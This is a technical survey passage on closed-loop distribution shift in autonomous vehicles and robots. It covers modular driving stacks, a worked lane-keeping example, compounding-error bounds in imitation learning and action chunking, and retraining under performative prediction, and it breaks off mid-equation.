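# Closed-loop distribution shift between learned modules in autonomous systems

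## How one learned module changes what its neighbors see

Closed-loop distribution shift is a change in the inputs to one part of an autonomous system caused by the system's own behavior. It occurs in robots, drones and self-driving cars, where software moves the machine and the machine's new position determines what its sensors pick up next. The subject combines machine learning research on how models fail on data unlike their training data with control theory research on when feedback keeps a machine on course and when it drives the machine off course.

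Engineers usually build autonomous systems from modules and test each module separately on recordings. A module can pass a properly run test, yet the assembled system can fail on the same roads and in the same weather because another module has led it into situations that the recordings don't cover.

### From sensor to vehicle and back

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design of a self-driving car. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data, and localization software matches the data to a map to find the car's position. Perception identifies objects in the data, along with their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Each of these is a module,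 meaning a separately specified part of the system that is either learned from data or written by hand. The delivery drone that Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) use as a running example in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* has the same sequence, except that it controls propellers instead of wheels.

Data passes from the sensor through perception, prediction and the planner to the controller, which moves the vehicle. That movement changes the sensor's position and therefore the next image that perception receives. A system operates in closed loop when its actions change its own later inputs. A policy is the rule, learned or designed, that turns observations into actions. A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting state, in which the policy's own actions produce every later state. On-policy data come from rollouts of the policy being trained or tested.

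Logged data, also called open-loop data, do not change in response to the output of the module under test. A human was usually driving when the data were recorded, so they cover the situations that human steering leads to. Data from machines that cannot stand up without help also depend on the controller used during collection. A balancing robot, for example, needs a working controller before anyone can collect data from it, as Lippi (2026) notes in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*.

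Some companies have since replaced the chain of modules with an end-to-end network, which developers train jointly from sensor input to planned path or control command. Nebot and Berrio Perez date Tesla's switch to 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. The robotaxi company Waymo combines the two approaches. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that learns end to end but still outputs explicit objects and road elements, with a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed trajectory. A checking layer is another module in the loop, and where it relies on the learned stack's own forecasts of other cars, it inherits their limits. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) makes this point about runtime safety conditions in general.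 Merging modules removes the interfaces between them, but the vehicle's movements still affect what its sensors record.

### Shift from outside and shift the system causes

A distribution describes which inputs occur and how often. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct output for each input stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone whose vision model learned from daytime images and then flies at night. Trees look different in the night images, but the model should still identify them as trees. In concept shift, the relation between input and correct output changes. When a drone's motors wear out, the same command no longer produces the same motion, so a learned model of the drone's dynamics makes errors even on familiar inputs.

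These terms describe what changed but not why. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of research on predictions that alter what they predict, classifies shifts by cause. Exogenous shift comes from outside the deployed model, as when a hospital's patient population ages. Endogenous shift follows from decisions that the model's deployment sets off, as when a triage model changes which patients arrive. For a vehicle, snow and a new city are exogenous, while a new controller, a retrained detector, and other drivers braking because the car now edges forward more boldly are endogenous.

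Sinha and colleagues call the second group "ego-influenced", after the ego vehicle, which is the vehicle the system controls. In their example, the drone first follows a slow, cautious policy and gathers data on how other aircraft and people behave around it, and engineers fit interaction models to those data. If the drone then relies on the models to fly aggressively, it gets into encounters that the cautious flights never produced, and the models become dangerously inaccurate even though the city has not changed.

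Some distribution shift has both external and internal causes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) mentions a car that takes a tunnel under a river because the bridge on its route has closed. The closure is external, but the planner chooses the tunnel. Separating the two causes is still useful because they call for different preparation. Engineers can prepare for night by driving at night before release. For shift that the system causes, the relevant data depend on the finished system, and any later correction to a module may again change the situations the system encounters.

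### A car that leaves its own test data

A small calculation shows the whole effect. A car drives along a lane, and e is its sideways distance from the center in meters. Something pushes it outward by 0.3 m at every step, say a steady crosswind. Perception outputs an estimate ê, and the controller steers back by k times that estimate, where k is the controller's gain. The next offset is therefore

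e′ = e − k·ê + 0.3

The perception module estimates the car's offset from the center exactly up to 0.5 m (ê = e), but it never outputs more than 0.5 m. The human drivers who made the test recordings always stayed within 0.5 m of the center, so the measured perception error on those recordings is zero.

| Step | True offset, k = 0.8 | True offset, k = 0.5 | Perception output, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
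| 1 | 0.300 m | 0.300 m | 0.300 m |
| 2 | 0.360 m | 0.450 m | 0.450 m |
| 3 | 0.372 m | 0.525 m | 0.500 m |
| 4 | 0.374 m | 0.575 m | 0.500 m |
| 5 | 0.375 m | 0.625 m | 0.500 m |
| 11 | 0.375 m | 0.925 m | 0.500 m |

The detector and its test result are the same in both columns. With k = 0.8, the car settles at 0.375 m, where the correction of 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3 m cancels the push. With k = 0.5, the car passes 0.5 m at the third step. From then on, the correction stays at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 m against a push of 0.3 m, so the car drifts another 0.05 m every step. A 1.8 m wide car in a 3.6 m lane crosses the line at step 11.

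Neither module is clearly at fault. The detector works well with the k = 0.8 controller, and with exact perception the k = 0.5 controller would be stable, though imprecise, settling at 0.6 m. This failure comes from combining the two, and the threshold, k = 0.6, appears in neither module's specification. A stronger wind can cause the same drift. If k stays at 0.8 but the wind strengthens to 0.45 m per step, the car moves through 0.45, 0.54 and 0.59 m and then also gains 0.05 m per step. An engineer who looked only at the detector's inputs could not tell the stronger wind from the weaker controller.

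Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, simulated a close counterpart of this effect. A drone flew circles of 35 to 45 m radius over a city, looking down from 40 m, and a simple learned predictor stored its images with their positions. The predictor located a new image by averaging the positions of similar stored images. The drone then followed oval paths under the same type of feedback controller as in training. It tracked an oval with a half-width of 38 m well. An oval with a half-width of 32 m took it over ground with few stored images, where position errors grew, and the drone left the region those images covered and became unstable. It did not recover, even though its perception was briefly correct again.

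Dean and Recht also construct an example to show that average error is the wrong thing to measure. Perception is exact everywhere in an interval except at a single point, so the average error over the interval is zero. But following a path that stays inside the interval and crosses that point makes an unstable system diverge.

The loop is guaranteed to stay well-behaved if its largest deviation under perfect perception, plus the perception error times the loop's amplification of that error, falls within the region where the error bound holds. In the lane example, that region is the tested half meter and the amplification is 1. At k = 0.8, the car would reach 0.375 m under perfect perception, so the loop tolerates perception errors up to 0.125 m. At k = 0.5, the car would reach 0.6 m even under perfect perception, so better accuracy within the tested half meter would not secure the guarantee.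 How accurate perception must be, and where, therefore depends on the controller.

### Three routes

In the lane example, the effect takes the most direct route, through the system's own states. Actions move the machine, and its position changes what it senses. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) call a version of this in robot navigation closed-loop distribution shift. Suppose engineers record the outputs of a robot's obstacle detector along the paths its planner chooses, then use those recordings to correct the detector with a statistical assurance. The corrected detector makes the planner choose different paths, so the robot views obstacles from unfamiliar angles and distances. The assurance covered the old paths and no longer applies.

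Small action errors along this route tend to grow over time as they lead the system into unfamiliar states, a process called compounding error. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) compares two versions of a trajectory predictor, one trained on logged data and one trained in closed loop. Their collision rates are identical at the start of a rollout and separate as it goes on, so a test of single forecasts would show no difference between them. Feedback can also limit an error. Lippi analyzes a network that works alongside a stabilizing controller and finds that a persistent error in the network's parameters produces a bounded displacement, whose size depends on how fast the loop corrects deviations. In the lane example, the loop removes 80 percent of a deviation per step at k = 0.8, and the push displaces the car by 0.375 m. At k = 0.5 the loop would remove 50 percent per step, and the same push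 would displace the car by 0.6 m. The displacement stays bounded only as long as the correction keeps working at the new position.

A learned module can also change what neighboring modules see by changing how other agents react. Recorded traffic cannot reproduce these reactions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares testing against a replay to stepping into a video in which the surrounding cars move but do not respond to the tested car. In *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), Binny and Dixit measure a predictor's errors while the ego vehicle drives without a safety margin, then use those errors to set one. The margin changes how the ego vehicle drives, other agents respond, and the measured errors no longer reflect the traffic.

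The resulting shift need not be covariate shift, because the correct forecast can change even when the forecaster's input does not. For example, a forecaster may receive exactly the same scene as before, with two cars approaching a merge, but the correct forecast can differ because the ego vehicle now yields where it used to go first. Ego-conditioned prediction tries to address this by adding the missing cause, the ego vehicle's intended path, to the forecaster's inputs.

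The remaining route is an update to a neighboring module, which does not require motion. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies models that feed one another in one direction only, such as a depth estimator whose output goes to a pedestrian detector. Even on a fixed test set, changing the depth estimator changes the pedestrian detector's inputs. The paper defines a self-defeating improvement as an update that makes one model better on its own test but makes a downstream model worse, even after engineers retrain the downstream model. It reports such cases in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images.

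A simpler version of this problem can occur in the lane car. Suppose an older detector overstated every offset by 60 percent, and engineers had set k = 0.5 with that detector in place. The overstatement makes up for the low gain, since 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, and the car holds 0.375 m. If the perception team then ships the detector from the table, which has zero error on the recordings, the car drifts out of its lane. An output of 0.48 m used to mean a true offset of 0.3 m and now means 0.48 m, so the same output needs a stronger correction than before. A new gain would fix this, but Wu and colleagues could not count on such a fix in their cases.

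### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical proofs cover every run that meets their assumptions, including untried ones. Some bound how fast a policy that imitates an expert drifts from the expert's behavior. Others address whether repeated retraining reaches performative stability, where a model is already optimal for the data its own deployment produces. Still others use a perception contract, a set-valued bound on what perception may output in each state, to find an invariant set, a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside. The weak point is always the assumptions, which may not hold for real cameras on real streets. For example, *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) derives a sufficient condition for stability from a model of perception's errors, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that model is in the situations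 the car reaches.

Controlled experiments can establish cause because they change one module and hold the rest fixed, but they are often small. Lippi's test bed, for example, is a single simulated joint with a network of eight hidden neurons. Experiments with simulated road users are also limited by how realistically the simulation reproduces their reactions.

Benchmarks offer less control but more breadth, and they can show when two testing methods disagree. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned driving planners on new real-world logs. For one of the two planners, the updated model had a lower error on logged data than the deployed model in 6 of 12 runs, but a worse closed-loop driving score in all 12. The other cars in the closed-loop tests either replayed their recordings or followed a simple car-following rule, so the benchmark is better evidence that logged error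 is misleading than that the closed-loop score predicts driving on real roads.

Vehicles on public roads encounter the real reactions of other road users, which simulators only approximate, over more miles than any experiment could cover. Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles. But operators change a fleet's software, maps and cities over the same months, and they choose which figures to publish. Road data can therefore show whether a system works in service, but seldom which module's change was responsible for the result.

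## Theorems on compounding error in imitation learning

The lane car drifted away from the states in its test data a few centimeters at a time. Researchers in imitation learning have proved how much such drift can hurt performance in the worst case, and under which conditions the harm stays small. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver, from recordings of what the expert saw and did. Behavior cloning, the simplest version, treats the recordings as ordinary training data, where each camera image comes with the correct steering angle. Like the lane car's test data, the recordings cover only states that the expert reached.

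### One mistake in a thousand

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the basic result in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Each step in a run of T steps has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the car is out of its lane. If the policy picks a different action from the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, its expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

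Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states and its tested error rate still applies. After the mistake, the test results no longer describe it, and the proof assumes a cost of 1 at every remaining step. Write ε₁, ε₂ and so on for the chance of a mistake at each step. A first mistake at step 1 costs at most T, one at step 2 costs at most T − 1, and so on:

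extra cost ≤ ε₁·T + ε₂·(T − 1) + … + ε_T·1 ≤ T·(ε₁ + … + ε_T) = T·(Tε) = T²ε

The per-step chances add up to Tε because ε is their average.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. Only an unusual policy, one that makes all its mistakes at the first step, would reach it. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the policy never recovers from one, the expected cost at step t is the probability that a mistake has happened by then, 1 − 0.999^t, which adds up to about 4.9 over the run. If each mistake affects only one step, the total is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

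| Steps in the run | Bound T²ε | Policy never recovers | Each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 40 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

At 1,000 steps the bound equals the largest cost possible, so it rules nothing out. The bound is still tight, meaning that some problems do show quadratic growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With an error rate of 0.001 on correct inputs, the model makes about 4.7 mistakes over 100 items when it predicts from its own outputs.

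The effect of a mistake on total cost depends on whether the expert could still correct it. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and Bagnell's original argument, as generalized by Ross and colleagues, compares a series of hypothetical runs in which the policy acts for some number of steps and then hands over to the expert. Two runs whose handovers are one step apart differ only in who chooses one action, so their costs differ only if the policy and the expert disagree there, and then by at most u. Adding up the T comparisons gives an extra cost of at most uTε.

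A driver who takes the wheel when the lane car is 0.6 m off center can steer back within a few steps, so u is small. On a mountain road with no barrier, u can be as large as T, so the bound is T²ε again. In the uTε bound, ε is the disagreement rate in states that the policy itself reaches, which a test on recordings does not measure.

### Letting the learner drive

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), to make that second error rate small. It works as follows:

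1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy drives. In early rounds the expert may still choose some of the actions, so that a poor policy does not spend the whole run in places a better one would never visit.
3. For every state the policy reached, the expert supplies the action that the expert would have taken there.
4. Engineers add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole pool.
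5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep whichever policy does best in validation.

If the lane car drifts to 0.6 m in step 2, the next training set contains that view together with a firm correction.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the average error of the best single policy on the data from all N rounds. The guarantee needs a strongly convex training loss, which the linear controllers of 2011 had but deep networks do not. It also assumes plentiful data in each round. With only a few runs per round, the proof requires on the order of u²T² rounds. If no policy of the chosen type can match the expert on the pooled data, ε_N stays large and the bound is of little use.

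Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. The controller steered from images of 25 × 19 pixels. With behavior cloning, more laps of human driving did not reduce the falls, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of about 1,000 labeled images each, and it never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned controller often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the demonstrations had no example of getting unstuck. The gain was much smaller in a handwriting task, where the policy's previous guess is only a minor part of its next input, and DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 percent.

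The drawback is that a flawed policy has to drive, and an expert has to label states without feeling the effect of the labels. This is hard to arrange on public roads, which is one reason the training data for ALVINN and PilotNet, two early driving networks, included synthesized off-center views, and why other driving networks are now trained in closed-loop simulation.

### A loss that removes the horizon

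For more than a decade, the T² bound was the standard argument against plain behavior cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the bound's penalty for long runs comes partly from the analysis. They used log loss, which is larger when the policy gives the expert's action less probability. Summed over a demonstration, log loss measures how likely the policy was to produce the expert's entire sequence of actions, so the analysis can count whole runs instead of steps. A run that never departs from the expert loses no reward relative to the expert, and a run that does depart loses at most R, the largest total reward available in a run.

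For n demonstrations, a deterministic expert and a finite set Π of candidate policies, the expected loss is at most of order R·log|Π|/n, compared with R·T·log|Π|/n in the older analysis. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and R = T = 100, the new bound is about 1.4 and the old one about 138, ignoring constant factors. The loss cannot exceed 100 in this example, so the old bound is uninformative. If a robot earns a single reward for finishing its task, R is 1 and the new bound does not depend on the length of the task.

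T²ε is still a correct bound, but it is pessimistic. This is because a policy that makes one mistake in each of a hundred runs can have the same average error rate as one that makes a hundred mistakes in a single run, even though the second policy's mistakes affect far fewer runs.

The assumptions are strict, requiring that the candidate policies include the expert's exact policy and that the learned policy use the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, the factor T returns. If the expert acts partly at random and every step can earn a reward, growth with T² is unavoidable unless a condition similar to recoverability holds. Under the favorable assumptions, methods that query the expert during training, such as DAgger, have no better worst-case guarantee. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the loss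 stayed flat or fell slightly as runs got longer.

Their analysis also assumes the recorded actions are the expert's own. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a two-action problem in which some of the labels are wrong. In that problem, the lower bound on the gap between learner and expert over a full run grows with the square root of T, even if the gap visible in the corrupted labels stays the same.

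### Two systems with the same recordings

A policy can exactly match a discrete action but not a continuous one, such as a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider a learner that estimates a smooth function from n noise-free samples. Its typical error is about 1/n, but its output is almost never exactly right. If every deviation counts as a mistake, ε is 1 and the T²ε bound is useless. Rounding the actions into bins makes exact matches possible again but adds rounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of learners, the worst-case error is at least of order T times the sum of the statistical error and the rounding error. More demonstrations reduce only the statistical error.

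Simchowitz and colleagues then study systems that look easy. The system is strongly stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a fixed percentage per step, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The learner receives demonstrations but does not know the system's dynamics and cannot practice. Its policy must be "simple", meaning that the action depends only on the current state, changes smoothly with it, and has the same random noise, if any, in every state.

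They construct a family of such problems in which a learner can reach a small training error δ, but for every simple policy, some problem in the family makes the expected cost at least a constant times 1.05^T·δ, up to a ceiling that does not depend on T. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The result covers every algorithm that learns from the demonstrations alone and outputs a simple policy, so switching from behavior cloning to offline reinforcement learning doesn't help.

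The core of the proof is a pair of systems that produce identical recordings. Each has two coordinates, x and y, and two commands, u and v. For one setting of the construction's parameter, the equations are:

System 1: x′ = 1.4x + 0.6y + u and y′ = −0.6x + 0.2y + v

System 2: x′ = −0.9x + 0.6y + u and y′ = 0.2y + v

With no commands, both systems settle to zero. In the demonstrations x is always 0, and both experts play u = −0.6y, which keeps x at 0. The experts would differ only if x were not 0, when the expert for system 1 would add −1.4x to u and the expert for system 2 would add 0.9x. Neither correction appears in any recording, just as no recording showed the lane car beyond half a meter.

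A smooth policy that copies u = −0.6y must add some multiple a·x near x = 0. Each step then multiplies x by 1.4 + a in system 1 and by −0.9 + a in system 2.

| Value of a | Factor in system 1 | Factor in system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 (expert 1) | 0 | −2.3 |
| 0.9 (expert 2) | 2.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| −0.25 | 1.15 | −1.15 |

Errors shrink only when the factor lies between −1 and 1. This requires a to be between −2.4 and −0.4 in system 1 and between −0.1 and 1.9 in system 2, so no value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, lets an error grow by 15 percent per step, which turns a millimeter into more than a meter after 50 steps. Setting a = 0 also fails in system 1, even though that system is stable when left alone, because the copied command −0.6y cancels the effect of y that normally pulls x back.

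Half of the runs begin in a separate region, which provides the initial push of x away from zero. The expert's action there is a complicated function that no learner can recover exactly from a finite number of demonstrations, and the remaining error causes the first deviation in x. When networks were trained on a system of this type, validation loss fell during training while rollout error rose, and every learned policy did worse than random commands.

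The theorem has several exceptions. A learner that knows the dynamics can restrict itself to policies that stabilize them. If the expert's states are spread around the usual path with a smooth probability density, the error of plain behavior cloning grows only polynomially with T, even for an unstable system, as long as the expert stabilizes it. Policies that break one of the "simple" conditions can also avoid exponential error. Suppose x′ is either ρx + u or −ρx + u, and the learner doesn't know which. A policy that alternates between u = −ρx and u = ρx brings x to zero within two steps in either case. Choosing between the two at random usually works as well, and diffusion policies, which generate actions from noise in a way that depends on the state, can represent such a choice. But for unstable systems with enough dimensions, the worst-case error grows as 2^T for every algorithm that has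 only ordinary expert demonstrations, whether or not its policies are simple.

### Why acting without looking can help

Most current robot policies are not "simple" because they predict a chunk, a sequence of several future actions, and carry out some or all of it before reading the sensors again. In practice, action chunking clearly outperforms predicting one action at a time, even though control engineers usually warn against acting without feedback. Researchers disagree about why it performs better.

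*Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) points out that having fewer decisions to get wrong does not automatically explain why chunking helps. If a chunk of 10 actions counts as a single decision, a run of 100 steps has 10 decisions instead of 100, but each contains 10 chances of a mistake. If the error rate per decision rises tenfold, to 0.01, the bound is 10 decisions × 100 steps × 0.01 = 10, the same as before.

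In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) attribute the gain from action chunking to stability. If the system damps disturbances by itself, earlier errors fade while the policy executes a chunk without reacting. For example, a system that keeps 80 percent of a disturbance per step has about 11 percent left after ten steps. They prove that with long enough chunks, the error over a whole run is at most a constant times the training error, regardless of the run length T. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. Predicting many actions but executing just one does not bring this benefit.

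The proof assumes that the system is stable without feedback and that each chunk is what a stabilizing controller would do on some, possibly inaccurate, model of the system. Many robot arms meet the first condition because a fast low-level controller pulls the hand towards each commanded position. Chunking ruined performance in a simulated running robot without that property. For such systems, Zhang and colleagues propose randomly disturbing the expert's actions during some demonstrations while recording the actions the expert intended. The error is then at most of order T times the training error for smooth systems that the expert stabilizes. On the running task, this method worked about as well as DAgger, without any labeling of the learner's own runs.

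Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, dispute that chunking itself explains the improvement. They compare it with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from k steps earlier. Their analysis assumes that the system does not amplify errors, but does not require it to damp them. If the state is off by e when a chunk begins, each of the k actions may be wrong by up to e, so the state may be off by up to (k + 1)·e when the chunk ends. After T/k chunks, the error may have grown by a factor of up to (k + 1)^(T/k).

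Lazzati and colleagues prove the same upper bound for delayed policies and show that, in the worst case, a chunked policy's error grows at least this fast. For T = 100, the factor is about 10³⁰ with single steps, 26 billion with chunks of 10, and 2,601 with chunks of 50. This is compatible with the result of Zhang and colleagues because the two analyses make different assumptions about the system. Chunking removes the dependence on T if errors fade by themselves, but only slows the growth if they merely persist.

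Their experiments only partly support the delay explanation. The table gives success rates in percent on four simulated manipulation benchmarks. The last column shows results for a policy that predicts chunks but executes one action at a time, picking the delay at random.

| Benchmark | Single step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
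| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero a fixed delay does better than chunking, but on Tool Hang it recovers only half of the gain from chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an averaging effect, in which a chunked policy learns to predict the same action from many earlier observations and so behaves like an ensemble of models. They also observe that human demonstrators pause, for example after reaching a drawer handle. A policy that receives only the current observation has no information about how long the pause has lasted, so it copies the pause badly.

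Experiments in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) are consistent with this. Compounding error strongly affected the best number of actions to execute at a time only in the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations. With that dataset, executing four actions at a time worked best even for a policy that imitated an expert whose actions did not depend on the past. Above 200 demonstrations, adding data changed the best number only slightly, and whether the expert's actions depended on the past mattered more.

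None of these studies directly measured whether errors fade. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) did, on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At each tested state, Goyal disturbed a single action by about the size of the policy's usual error and tracked the deviation while the robot replayed the rest of its actions. Over 24 steps, the deviation clearly shrank in at most 5.5 percent of states on any task, clearly grew in 3 to 31 percent, depending on the task, and did neither in the rest. Most of the growth came early and then flattened out, so over 8 steps the deviation clearly grew in 40 to 85 percent of states. It also rarely shrank when the policy could react at every step.

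An early rise is compatible with the stability assumption, which allows a temporary increase before the decay. A deviation that rises and then stays constant fits Lazzati and colleagues' assumption better. However, the measurement covers only one disturbance at a time, in simulation, and does not test whether the robot completes its task. The type of command probably matters too, because an arm that receives absolute target positions will return to them after a push, while an arm that replays relative movements will keep its offset.

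### What the bounds mean for one robot

An upper bound such as T²ε holds for every robot that meets its assumptions, but it can far exceed a robot's actual cost. In the worked example, actual costs of 4.9 and 0.1 are both consistent with a bound of 10. The owner can reduce this uncertainty by estimating u, which means putting the robot slightly off course, letting the expert take over, and recording the cost of the recovery. The error rate ε requires more care because it applies only to the inputs on which it was measured. For example, the old value no longer applies after an update to the detector that feeds the policy.

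A lower bound proves only that at least one bad system exists within a family that the authors chose, so the owner of a warehouse arm cannot conclude from it that the arm will diverge. Foster and colleagues' walking robot, which also has continuous actions, did no worse on longer runs. The lower bound does show that a stable machine, a smooth policy and a low validation error do not together guarantee a small error in operation. To rule out the bad case, the owner needs evidence from outside the demonstrated path, such as demonstrations with deliberate disturbances, expert labels for the policy's own runs, or a test like Goyal's on the actual machine.

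Such a test also indicates which theorem is relevant. If disturbances fade, action chunks of moderate length can keep the error independent of the task length T. If disturbances persist without growing while the policy is in control, new errors add to old ones, so in the worst case the deviation grows in proportion to T and the accumulated cost in proportion to T². If disturbances grow at every step, no number of undisturbed demonstrations will guarantee safe operation over a long run.

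## Theorems on retraining when deployment changes the data

When engineers find that a deployed module is receiving unfamiliar inputs, they usually collect the new data and retrain the module. In DAgger, an expert labels the new data. In other systems, the labels come from what happened next, such as whether another car gave way. Retraining changes how the vehicle drives, which changes the data again.

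Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the data they face. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) founded the field with *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank charges high interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative sentence such as "I apologize" carries out an act instead of describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

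Their central concept is the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that appears when a model with parameters θ is deployed. If θ is the gain of the lane car from the first section, D(0.8) contains offsets up to 0.375 m, while D(0.5) contains offsets beyond the lane line. The map depends only on the current model, not on earlier ones, so deploying the same model again produces the same distribution.

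### Stable models and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if it minimizes loss on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining a stable model on that data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stable forecasts from optimal ones with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time after a forecast of 50 percent, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 75 percent is stable because the true chance is then 70 + 0.2 × 25 = 75 percent. The optimal forecast of 83.3 percent overstates the resulting chance of 76.7 percent, but its average squared error is 0.183 instead of 0.188 because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

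Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) calls these two ways of lowering the loss "learning" and "steering". A forecaster in a car could also gain by steering in this sense, for example through forecasts that make the planner drive so cautiously that nobody nearby has a reason to react. Retraining only searches for stable models, which the survey compares to echo chambers because the data collected under a stable model provide no evidence against it, even when a better model exists.

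### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model. The condition involves three numbers:

- The sensitivity s limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models are a distance r apart, their data distributions are at most s·r apart, measured by the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
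- The strong convexity γ is the least rate at which the slope of the loss rises as the parameters move away from the best setting.
- The smoothness β is the greatest rate at which that slope changes as a data point or the parameters move.

Retraining converges if s < γ/β. The proof compares two deployed models a distance r apart:

1. Their data distributions differ by at most s·r.
2. Retraining on the data from model 1 gives the point where the average loss on those data has zero slope. On the data from model 2, the slope at that point is at most β·s·r.
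3. On the data from model 2, the slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the minimum, so the point lies within β·s·r/γ of that minimum.

The two retrained models are therefore at most sβ/γ times as far apart as the original ones. If that factor is below 1, each round of retraining brings the models closer together, and they converge to the same stable model from any starting point. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable model about a thousandfold.

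The simplest case has one parameter. Let θ be a forecast, in meters, of how far other drivers will give way at a merge. A fixed planner merges more boldly when the forecast is larger, and bolder merging makes the others give way further. If they give way by 1 + sθ meters, retraining with squared loss sets the next forecast to exactly that amount:

θ′ = 1 + sθ

For squared loss γ equals β, so the theorem requires s < 1. With s = 0.5, a forecast that starts at 0 moves through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 towards 2, where forecast and outcome agree. With s = 1.2, it moves through 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and keeps growing. A stable forecast still exists at −5, but retraining from any other starting point moves away from it. Real drivers would stop giving way long before the forecasts became absurd, and the linear rule would break down, resulting in near misses or a collision.

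Convergence depends on strong convexity as well as on the limit on sensitivity. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case with a linear loss, which is not strongly convex, where retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever however small s is. Retraining can also fail to converge when the response to the forecast is abrupt. Suppose a car pulls out if the forecast chance that a cyclist will wait is above one half, and the cyclist rides on whenever the car pulls out and waits whenever it hangs back. A forecast of 1 makes the car pull out, so the cyclist rides on and the retrained forecast is 0. The car then hangs back, the cyclist waits, and the next forecast is 1 again, so no forecast is stable.

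Retraining may still converge when the condition fails. In a credit-scoring simulation built on 18,357 real records, Perdomo and colleagues replaced full retraining with single gradient steps. These converged when applicants responded weakly, although none of the tested sensitivities met the theoretical cutoff for that method. The theorem for full retraining assumes unlimited data. The finite-sample version requires s < γ/(2β) and a number of samples per round that grows exponentially with the number of values in each data point, so it is useless for camera images.

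### Two modules that each fit perfectly

In the one-parameter case, a module disturbs its own data. In a vehicle, the disturbance often passes through a neighbor. Suppose the planner now uses a learned merging speed φ, in meters per second, instead of reading the forecast as it drives. The forecaster learns how far others give way at that speed, and the planner learns which speed suits the room that the forecaster reports:

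θ′ = a + bφ and φ′ = c + dθ

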